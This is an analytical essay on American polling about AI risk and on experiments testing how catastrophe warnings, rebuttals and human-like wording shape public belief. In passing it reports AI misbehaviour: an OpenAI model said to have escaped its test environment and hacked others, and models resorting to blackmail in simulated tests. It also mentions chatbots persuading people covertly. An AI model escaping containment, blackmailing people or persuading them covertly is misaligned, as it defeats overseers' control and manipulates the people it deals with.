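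Poll answers that use the word "likely" are hard to interpret. In YouGov's polling of April 2023, 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70 percent said the same of nuclear weapons, 62 percent of an act of God and 25 percent of an alien invasion. Many respondents probably use "somewhat likely" to mean that they can imagine the thing happening, or that it would be terrible. In the Yahoo poll, 60 percent also thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change.

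People seem to think harder about AI when a poll question names it. In March 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 percent were concerned. In April 2023, 46 percent were concerned about AI alone, even though the broader question also covers AI. Opinion may have changed in the three years between the polls, but people asked about technology in general may also not think of AI, or may think of harmless technologies such as household appliances.

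Roser left out every poll based on panels that anyone can join, including YouGov's. Such panels can attract people who click through for the payment or for fun, and their answers can badly distort the figures for extreme beliefs. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel and got 3 percent. Some of Politico's 17 percent may be such respondents, since Public First also polled online. But they cannot explain why Quinnipiac found 38 percent very concerned about human survival, because Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers.

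Quinnipiac also asked respondents whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose human misuse and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. Most respondents were therefore more worried about human misuse than about the threat in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a superintelligence that nobody controls. A literacy course that persuaded everybody that autonomous AI will never harm humanity might do little to reassure someone who is worried about terrorists or dictators using it.

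The trend is much less dramatic when the wording stays the same. When YouGov repeated its question about the end of the human race on 20 November 2023, 43 percent were concerned, three points fewer than in April. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36 percent were concerned in a late 2024 survey with nearly identical wording. If that survey is comparable, concern about extinction fell for a year and a half after the open letters. By September 2026 it had risen well above the 2023 level, but only among people on one side of politics.

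### Worry without priority

Far more people still worry about AI than rank it among their top political issues. In a poll for The Argument, an American magazine, roughly a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI among their two most important issues. Some of that 6 percent were surely thinking of jobs or data centres.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 Americans on 14 April 2023, partly to check YouGov's results. Asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 percent picked nuclear war and 4 percent picked AI. About 22 percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, but 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI. Eleven days earlier, YouGov had found 46 percent "concerned". Fewer people may say they worry because "worry" suggests an involuntary feeling, whereas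 "concerned" can describe a considered opinion.

AI looks more important when polls ask about policy. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and around half said that promoting innovation was highly important. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they did not have to choose between them. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards did include a trade-off, and 86 percent still supported independent standards "even if it slows down AI development".

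When pollsters ask about several harms, people tend to worry most about the more immediate ones. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which 63 percent of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13 percent said it helps. For job creation, 56 percent said it hurts and 21 percent said it helps. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research and tools, asked people about 16 possible concerns. They worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

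AI may not remain a low priority for voters. Discussing The Argument's poll, its analysts suggested that a crisis could change this quickly, and compared AI with abortion. They said that polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade did not show how much the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022. If they are right, a serious accident could lead many people who now worry about AI, but give it low priority, to vote on the issue, whatever campaigners on either side do.

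### Liberals and conservatives diverge

Before 2023, party differences were small, though social conservatives were slightly more uneasy about some uses of AI. The differences were still small in 2023, when 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In September 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives.

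If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, the change among them alone would raise the national figure by nearly five points. A newspaper could then report that Americans had become more afraid of extinction, even though most had not.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans that left overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest almost unchanged. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans.

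Other polls from 2026 also found more concern among Democrats than Republicans, but the size of the gap varied. Roser reports that in Pew's June survey 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In Labow's figures from September, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters. Clearer Thinking, by contrast, found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern in October 2025. Either the gap was still narrow then, or averaging concern over 16 issues hid it.

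The obvious explanation is that people take cues from politicians they trust. Trump returned to office in January 2025, has promoted AI as a source of economic strength and dismissed warnings about existential risk. That gave his supporters reason to feel better about the technology and his opponents reason to feel worse. Such cues can change what people say about AI even if they learn nothing about it. A literacy campaign associated with either party might become another cue.

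Despite this split, majorities in both parties wanted strict regulation of AI in the Rutgers survey, at 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans. Neither party has won much trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, while 39 percent said neither party could do a good job.

### The United States beside Europe and Asia

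Americans are unusually uneasy about AI. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 34 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was about half in the United States and Italy, but only 16 percent in South Korea. The figures David Sacks cited for China and the United States show a similar contrast.

These differences are hard to explain by exposure to AI, or to warnings about it, alone. South Koreans live in one of the most connected countries in the world and could read about the 2023 letters as easily as Italians could. However, Pew asked about AI in daily life, and a person can welcome a translation app while fearing superintelligence. The word for "concerned" may also be stronger in some languages than in others. To test the effect of warnings, a researcher would need to measure how opinion in each country changed after a particular warning,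 not just the level of concern.

### What happened in 2023?

The case that the warnings raised public concern about AI rests on timing. Pew recorded its low reading in December 2022 and its high reading in August 2023. Between them came the pause letter in March and the extinction statement at the end of May, both widely covered in newspapers.

YouGov's figures fit this account badly. Its first poll came just after the pause letter and its second nearly six months after the extinction statement. If the statement had caused lasting fear, concern about the end of the human race should have risen between the two polls, but it fell by three points. That fall is near the limit of what chance could produce, so it may not be real, but it is certainly not evidence of a large rise. The statement could have caused a scare in June that faded by November. The pause letter could also have raised concern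 before 3 April, and YouGov's figures cannot rule that out because they include no earlier poll. However, Monmouth's polls had already recorded a rise of more than ten points in existential worry before the letter or the statement appeared.

A second possible explanation for the rise in concern is the arrival of the products themselves. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so Pew's December survey came only two weeks later, before most people had tried it. By the following August, most had either used it or heard about pupils using it for homework. If this explanation is right, people with more experience of AI should be more concerned. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. But frequent users probably also read more about AI, including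 the warnings.

Later survey data are evidence against the simplest version of the product explanation, in which each new user becomes more concerned. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of American adults were using chatbots by February 2026, substantially more than in the summer of 2024. Pew's measure of concern hardly changed between those dates, though on this explanation it should have risen again. A more careful version could still be correct, in which people are unsettled when they first discover what the technology can do, whether or not they go on to use it.

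Fear for jobs may also have contributed, since ChatGPT could do work that many people had thought safe from automation, such as writing, translation and programming. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026, again without a matching rise in overall concern. Pew's published series on that question does not go back to 2022, so nobody can use it to check whether job fears and concern jumped together.

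Several of these causes most likely worked at once and reinforced each other. The warnings were newsworthy because the products were impressive, and people took the products more seriously because famous scientists were alarmed. If so, it makes little sense to divide the 14 points among the causes. It still makes sense to ask what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-4 and nobody had written an open letter, but Pew's series can't be used to answer that question.

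### What happened in 2026?

Warnings were even more prominent in 2026, and came from more powerful people. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for slower development. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings are marketing. The share who thought the leaders were sincere is fairly high, given that 74 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

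Yet much of the year's rise in negative opinion had happened before those September warnings. Quinnipiac's measure of "more harm than good" reached 55 percent in March, and Gallup recorded an eight-point rise in May. When Quinnipiac asked again in September, after news of rogue AI agents and new warnings, the figure was 53 percent. The warnings therefore produced no visible increase in general pessimism about AI, though they may have increased fear for human survival in particular. Quinnipiac's September report gives no earlier figure for that question, so the 73 percent does not show whether that fear had grown.

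Earlier warnings, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the campaigns that paid or recruited online influencers in 2025 and 2026, could also have affected public opinion. But people had many other reasons to think badly of AI.

Jobs were an obvious concern. In March, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press he could picture self-driving trucks running on his motorway day and night. Fear for jobs might also explain why young people became more negative, as they have most of their careers ahead of them. Nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, according to Gallup figures summarised by Semafor.

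Data centres were another source of public concern about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in BusinessWorld, 61 percent of Americans were concerned about how much electricity AI needs. Ortutay and Sanders write that data centres had become a prominent issue in major election races by autumn. Pew's October survey found growing pessimism about AI's effect on the environment, as would be expected if data centres were adding to concern about AI.

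Party politics best fits the contrast between liberals and conservatives. A warning that reached everybody, or an accident that frightened everybody, should have raised concern among conservatives at least a little. Warnings may have raised their concern and Trump's reassurance may have lowered it again, which would also result in no net change. Party cues cannot fully explain opinion, however, because about half of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in June, even though a president of their own party was promoting it.

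The influence may also run from opinion to events. Candidates campaign against data centres because voters already dislike them, and newspapers commission polls on extinction because readers are already interested. Even company heads may find it easier to call for a slowdown once most of the public wants one. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans already held that view in February 2026. AP-NORC's figure in September, after the company heads had spoken, was 64 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the two pollsters offered different answer options, and 16 percent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure". Still, the calls for a slowdown seem more likely to have followed public opinion than to have shaped it.

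### Data that could separate the causes

Tracking changes in opinion requires, at a minimum, repeated and comparable questions, which Our World in Data notes are rare for AI. Most surveys measure opinion at a single moment. A pollster who asked the same question every day, as some do about presidents, could see whether concern jumped in the week of a warning and whether it lasted two months. A slow rise through weeks with no warnings would suggest another cause, such as wider use of AI or worsening job prospects.

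Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be better still. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports on two rounds of questions about AI, in February–March and June–July 2026, with mostly the same respondents. In the first round, 42 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17 percent expected a positive one. Both rounds came before the September warnings. In a third round, researchers could ask the same people whether they had heard of the warnings, then compare how much opinions had changed among those who had and those who hadn't.

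As an invented example, suppose 40 percent of the respondents had heard a warning, and concern rose from 50 to 58 percent among them and from 40 to 45 percent among the rest. National concern would have risen 6.2 points, from 44 to 50.2 percent. Concern rose eight points among people who heard the warning and five among those who didn't, so the warning might explain the three-point difference. Since it reached only 40 percent of people, it would account for 1.2 points of the national rise (0.4 × 3). Even this could be too high, because people who hear about warnings follow the news and would also have heard about job losses and rogue agents.

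The explanations also differ over who should change most, and on which questions:

- If warnings are responsible, fear for human survival should rise more than fear for privacy or jobs, and should rise soonest among people who saw the warnings.
- If it is jobs, the change should be largest among people in occupations that AI has begun to affect.
- If it is data centres, people who live near a planned site should change more than similar people elsewhere.
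- If it is party cues, opinion should move after a party's leaders take a position, and in opposite directions on the two sides.

A survey already under way when a warning about AI appears can also help show whether the warning changed opinion. Researchers can compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after. The two groups should be fairly similar, provided that the pollster was not contacting easy-to-reach people first. This comparison is close to an experiment, but it measures only the immediate effect, and another big story on the same day would make it hard to isolate the effect of the warning.

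Doom narratives alone probably did not make Americans wary of AI, since much of the wariness in polls from 2023 to 2026 concerns other things and rose at other times. These polls cannot be used to measure how much a particular warning increases a reader's fear, because they were not designed for that. To measure it, researchers have to randomly assign who reads the warning.

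## Experiments that show people warnings of catastrophe

In the largest experiments on this question, reading five headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing one. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the experiments in 2024, mainly to test whether talk of existential risk draws concern away from AI's present harms. They found no consistent sign that it does. The most direct test of the literacy proposal would be to show people a rebuttal of a doom narrative and ask them weeks later what they believe, but nobody seems to have done this.

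### Who says the warnings distract

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces the complaint that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from current problems to a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. The complaint gained prominence after the release of ChatGPT. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País that concentrating on such a dramatic idea "only takes the focus away" from problems that matter today. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, called the warnings a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also wanted attention to stay on current problems, so the view is not confined to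 the industry's opponents.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms in two steps. The first is that such talk has four effects: it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that anything with those effects distracts from present harms. On investment, Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that the warnings caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry, and more money could also pay for work on present harms. Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which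 published the pause letter, so critics may want to check the reasoning for themselves.

When the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown, Lennard (2026) renewed the charge, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that such warnings distract from existing harms. She notes that they spoke just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Perhaps they wanted to change the subject. Yet that opposition had grown during three years of prominent warnings about extinction. This counts against a strong version of the distraction hypothesis, though opposition might have grown faster without the warnings.

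Price replies to *Nature*'s editors that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that regulators will have to deal with both anyway. An experiment can test whether people do care about both. Hoes and Gilardi did not study the separate question of whether executives gain influence over legislators.

### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online research. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024 for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June for Study 3. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody could take part twice.

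Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second read five about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in how well or how sensationally they were written.

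In Study 1, participants then rated AI's *capability*, defined as how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given harm. This wording combines what AI could do with what it will do. Someone who is sure that an advanced AI could design a deadly virus, but thinks it very unlikely that anybody will let it, might answer 5 out of 5 or 2 out of 5, depending on which half of the question she noticed. Hoes and Gilardi realised afterwards that people might also be factoring in how bad the harm would be.

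In Study 2, they therefore asked separately about *likelihood* (the chance that something will happen within the next ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 included all three measures. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with the control group. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

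| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
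| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The warnings had a small effect. The rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is 7 percent of the scale's range. In Study 3, which used a ten-point scale, the rise was only about 3 percent of the range and was not statistically significant after adjustment.

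The warnings had their clearest effect on answers to the most ambiguous question. The article gives no matching figure for the change in the perceived *likelihood* of catastrophe, so readers can tell that the headlines made people think AI could, or might, cause one, but not whether people came to expect it within ten years.

Most of the estimates suggest that warnings of catastrophe increased people's concern about present harms rather than distracting from them. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply to the article, treats it as normal that worrying about one thing AI might do makes people readier to worry about another. It also points out that Hoes announced the result with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom". Any bias she had was probably not in favour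 of the people giving the warnings.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who read the warnings thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This is roughly what the distraction hypothesis predicts. A person who has just thought about the end of humanity may find a biased hiring program less terrible by comparison.

### Why 69 hypotheses matter

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Even if none of the effects were real, about three or four of the 69 tests should pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), and preregistration doesn't lower that number.

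Adjusting the p-values deals with this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The crudest method multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, so with 69 tests, only an original p below about 0.0007 would count as significant. Gentler methods detect more real effects but also produce a few more false positives. With either approach, a result such as p = 0.04 that would seem convincing on its own can stop being convincing when it is one of many.

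A strict statistical adjustment makes distraction harder to detect, and so makes "no distraction" easier to report. After adjustment, the fall in Study 2 had a p-value of 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. That is not meaningfully different from 0.049, so it would be a mistake to discard the result for missing the threshold.

Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt the fall found in Study 2. The fall did not reappear in a new sample, and the estimates for immediate harms were all slightly positive before any adjustment. The published effect and its p-value imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points on impact in Study 3. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as Study 2's but not a small one. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.16 points, under 2 percent of the scale.

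The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, and differences between the studies may explain the gap. Half of the people in Study 2 were British. Each participant in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement per type of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Perhaps the warnings do distract British readers, or perhaps one of the statements in Study 2 drew unusual ratings. An experiment in Britain with the Study 3 questions could show which explanation is right.

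### How far the result reaches

Hoes and Gilardi state in their title that the narratives "do not distract", but in their results section they report only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is the claim the data support. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which also seems about right.

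Five headlines provide very little exposure, and by 2024 most participants had presumably met the idea already. An effect that takes months of coverage to build up, in either direction, would not show in an experiment lasting a few minutes. The rewriting by ChatGPT also removed the photographs, famous names and tabloid capitals that may give real warnings much of their force. Because the control group read nothing, some of the rise in perceived capability could be a demand effect.

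The participants all came from one paid panel, Prolific, but random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair even if the panel's members are unusual. It can't guarantee that a retired farmer who never fills in surveys would respond in the same way.

The date may matter more, since all three studies came before negative opinion increased in 2026. A survey by Chapman University, reported in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), found Americans more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. The warnings have also changed. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a messaging firm ran that summer. Participants found catastrophic risk much more plausible after hearing about a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment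 and hacked others. There was no control group, and the firm gives no figures. Still, a headline about a real incident is a different stimulus from one about a possible event, and Hoes and Gilardi could not have tested it in 2024.

How Hoes and Gilardi measured concern also limits what they can conclude about distraction. People rated each harm separately, so they could rate every harm highly even though their attention is limited. Studies 1 and 2 included a ranking and a question about the importance of other social issues, which better reflect the idea that concern is limited, but the article bases its conclusion on the ratings.

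Scarcity is much more obvious in institutions. Suppose a parliamentary committee can hold ten hearings on AI a year. If it gives four to extinction, at most six are left for everything else, even if every voter in the country is as worried about biased software as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as humanlike, also separates individuals from institutions. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling the effects on policy agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Most of the argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct is about these institutional effects. To test it, a researcher would have to count hearings, grants or column inches before and after a burst of warnings, and find a comparison to show what would have happened without the warnings.

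### Longer warnings, smaller studies

No other team appears to have repeated Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Newer studies use longer material, including two from 2026, but neither of those two tests distraction. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports a reading experiment at New York University, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports a survey of people at a Harvard talk.

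Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) reports a smaller experiment, done for an Oxford master's dissertation, that bears on whether warnings raise fear. In it, 1,200 Americans read one of three articles about AI catastrophe or nothing. Among those who read the most frightening article, 9 percent rated the existential risk "extremely high", against 2 percent of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The groups differed in the same way when asked how likely such a catastrophe was within five and ten years, which helps to fill the gap in Hoes and Gilardi's article. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi also tested many things, but they preregistered their 69 hypotheses, so readers can see how many there were.

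The pilot study behind *Effective AI Outreach* is weaker evidence than it looks. People spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79 percent then said that they had become more concerned. But they were judging their own change in concern, and reporting it to someone who had just tried to persuade them. Far fewer people change their answers when researchers ask for a number before and after they see the material.

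The research group AI Impacts asked about 500 Americans for the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause extinction or leave people largely powerless. They then read one short argument and gave the probability again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that 65 percent gave the same answer, 20 percent went up and 15 percent went down, and the average rose by about 1.3 percent. More people changed their answers, in both directions, when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to put a slider back exactly where it was. One of the arguments was a dummy that consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people found it about as compelling as the real ones. A good part of the change in this poll was therefore probably noise.

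The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising the estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. A reader's comment under the post suggests that participants may have moved towards the experts' figure. The argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5 percent, and the median participant had started at 11 percent. If so, accurately reporting experts' fears can make members of the public less afraid, and it is hard to say whether a campaign that publicised the figure would count as a warning or as reassurance.

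### Rebuttals

AI Impacts also came closest to testing a rebuttal, though largely by accident. Its first poll listed counterarguments under each argument for AI risk. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. This puzzled the researchers, because many of the people who lowered their estimate said they found the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

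If up and down were equally likely, a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 would come up only about once in 80 tries. However, the poll included just 40 people, and AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy". Participants were not randomly assigned to see the counterarguments, since the rounds took place at different times with different people. They gave their second answer minutes after the first. Another comment on the post suggests adding a reply to each counterargument, which might push the estimates back up. In that case, the poll would have measured the effect of which side people read last.

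Messages that praise AI don't directly rebut warnings of catastrophe either. Hoes and Gilardi's benefit headlines described useful things that AI can do, and a person can believe all of them and still fear extinction. According to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), Gilardi and other colleagues have described an "effective accelerationist" narrative that does deny the danger, holding that the benefits of rapid development outweigh minimal risks. The three experiments did not include it. Engagious tried a "techno-optimistic" script on its focus groups and found that people mostly did not believe the promises about health, food and the economy. But the firm wrote both scripts and was looking for a winning argument in favour of safety rules, so it had little reason to make the optimistic one as good as possible.

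Research on conspiracy theories gives some reason to think that a proper rebuttal could work. Conversations with an AI chatbot can substantially reduce belief in these theories, and Costello and colleagues found in earlier work that the reduction was still present two months later. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that beliefs changed most when the chatbot relied on evidence and reasoned rebuttal rather than on building rapport or telling stories. This is encouraging for efforts to teach people about AI through explanation.

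The analogy is limited because settled facts refute the claim that the moon landings were faked, while serious researchers still disagree about whether a future superintelligence would kill everyone. A chatbot could correct particular errors about how present systems work, but it could only offer arguments on the main question.

A well-argued rebuttal may also persuade people for reasons other than its accuracy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and skilled human persuaders try to change the views of thousands of people in Britain on political issues. Persuaders who made more checkable claims shifted opinions more. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell the two apart.

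### Weeks and months later

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions once, straight after the headlines, and so did Johanna and AI Impacts. No published experiment seems to have measured whether a warning about AI catastrophe, or a rebuttal, still has an effect weeks later. The closest evidence is about persuasion on other political issues.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked to a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, between five and ten months. By then, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. The AI's remaining effect is unlikely to be a demand effect,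 since few people would still be trying to please a researcher months later.

Nobody knows whether beliefs about AI fade at the same speed. If they did, the 0.28-point effect in Hoes and Gilardi's first study would shrink to about 0.1 points after a month and 0.04 after ten months. Assuming a standard deviation of 1 point, researchers need about 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 points, and about 9,800 in each group for a difference of 0.04. The need for such large samples may be one reason why nobody has tested how long the effect lasts.

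Repetition might sustain an effect, since people who follow the news see more than five headlines a year, but outside experiments they also ignore most of what reaches them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which chatbots covertly tried to influence people for eight weeks and moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case moved them by 0.36, over ten times as much. Survey experiments are more like that single conversation, because participants have agreed to pay attention to a topic somebody else chose. Newspaper readers have not agreed to this, and neither have most of the people a literacy campaign would need to reach.

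## Experiments that compare ways of describing the risk

Some critics object to the vocabulary of AI news as much as to its predictions. Journalists and companies often write that AI systems "think", "want" or "decide", and these critics say readers who take such verbs literally overestimate the systems and may fear them more. If so, a campaign could calm people simply by persuading journalists to choose other verbs. Experiments so far suggest this would achieve little. An article's topic seems to affect readers much more, but the main study comparing topics measured which messages people found compelling rather than what they came to believe.

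### Human-like language

Betty Li Hou and three colleagues tested the critics' assumption in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computer science. They analysed answers from 815 people, 718 of whom took part in the comparison of wordings. Each of the 718 read seven or eight pages from three published articles. The articles were about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which choose what websites suggest to shoppers and viewers. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

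For each topic, the researchers wrote two versions of a passage with the same content. To make the AI sound less human-like in one version, they replaced verbs associated with people or rewrote sentences so that people were using the AI as a tool. For example, "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is being used to produce content". They also changed a statement that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" to say that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

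Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. With the two topics combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI will match human teachers.

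An ordinary significance test could not have supported that conclusion. A large p-value means only that researchers failed to find an effect, perhaps because there is none or because the study was too small. Hou and colleagues instead used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Suppose a coin lands heads in five of ten tosses. A fair coin does this about 25 percent of the time, while a coin weighted to land heads 80 percent of the time does it less than 3 percent of the time. The result is about nine times as likely with the fair coin, so the Bayes factor is about nine in favour of fairness.

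Similarly, the answers about AI's effect on society were about eight times as likely if human-like wording made no difference as they were if it made a difference. Hou and colleagues treat a factor below 3 as inconclusive and one above 10 as strong evidence.

A Bayes factor also depends on how large the researchers expect any effect to be. Hou and colleagues assumed that it would usually lie within half a point of zero, on a scale spanning four points. When they halved that assumed size, the evidence for "no effect" weakened. For articles about language models, the factor for AI's effect on society fell from 6.6 to 3.4. The experiment is good evidence against a sizeable effect, but not against a tiny one.

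The evidence is also least certain on loss of control, the risk that matters most for doom narratives. Among people who read about language models, those who read the human-like version ended up 0.12 points more worried about loss of control, relative to their starting point, than those who read the other version. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.15 points, so the true effect could be zero or could be more than a quarter of a point. An experiment would need roughly 550 readers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 0.12, but this one had 175 and 162.

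Another 97 people read extracts about catastrophic risk from a Center for AI Safety paper, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic research in which AI models resorted to blackmail in simulated tests. The table gives the average change in each group's answers, on scales spanning four points.

| Articles read | AI's effect on society (higher = better) | Confidence in safety testing | Agreement that humans could lose control |
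|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, other wording | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, other wording | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Catastrophic risk | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The articles about catastrophe made people's views of AI's effect on society more negative by 10 percent of the scale's range (Bayes factor over 147,000). Confidence in safety testing also fell (Bayes factor 37). Opinions about whether AI will replace workers hardly changed.

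Agreement with statements about loss of control fell in all five groups, even among people who had just read about catastrophe. The researchers classed this result as inconclusive. The fall may be explained by a change in the statements, which were more extreme after the reading. Before reading, people judged whether humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards, they judged whether humans might be unable to turn advanced AI off. The groups had started within 0.06 points of each other, and agreement fell least among readers of the catastrophe articles.

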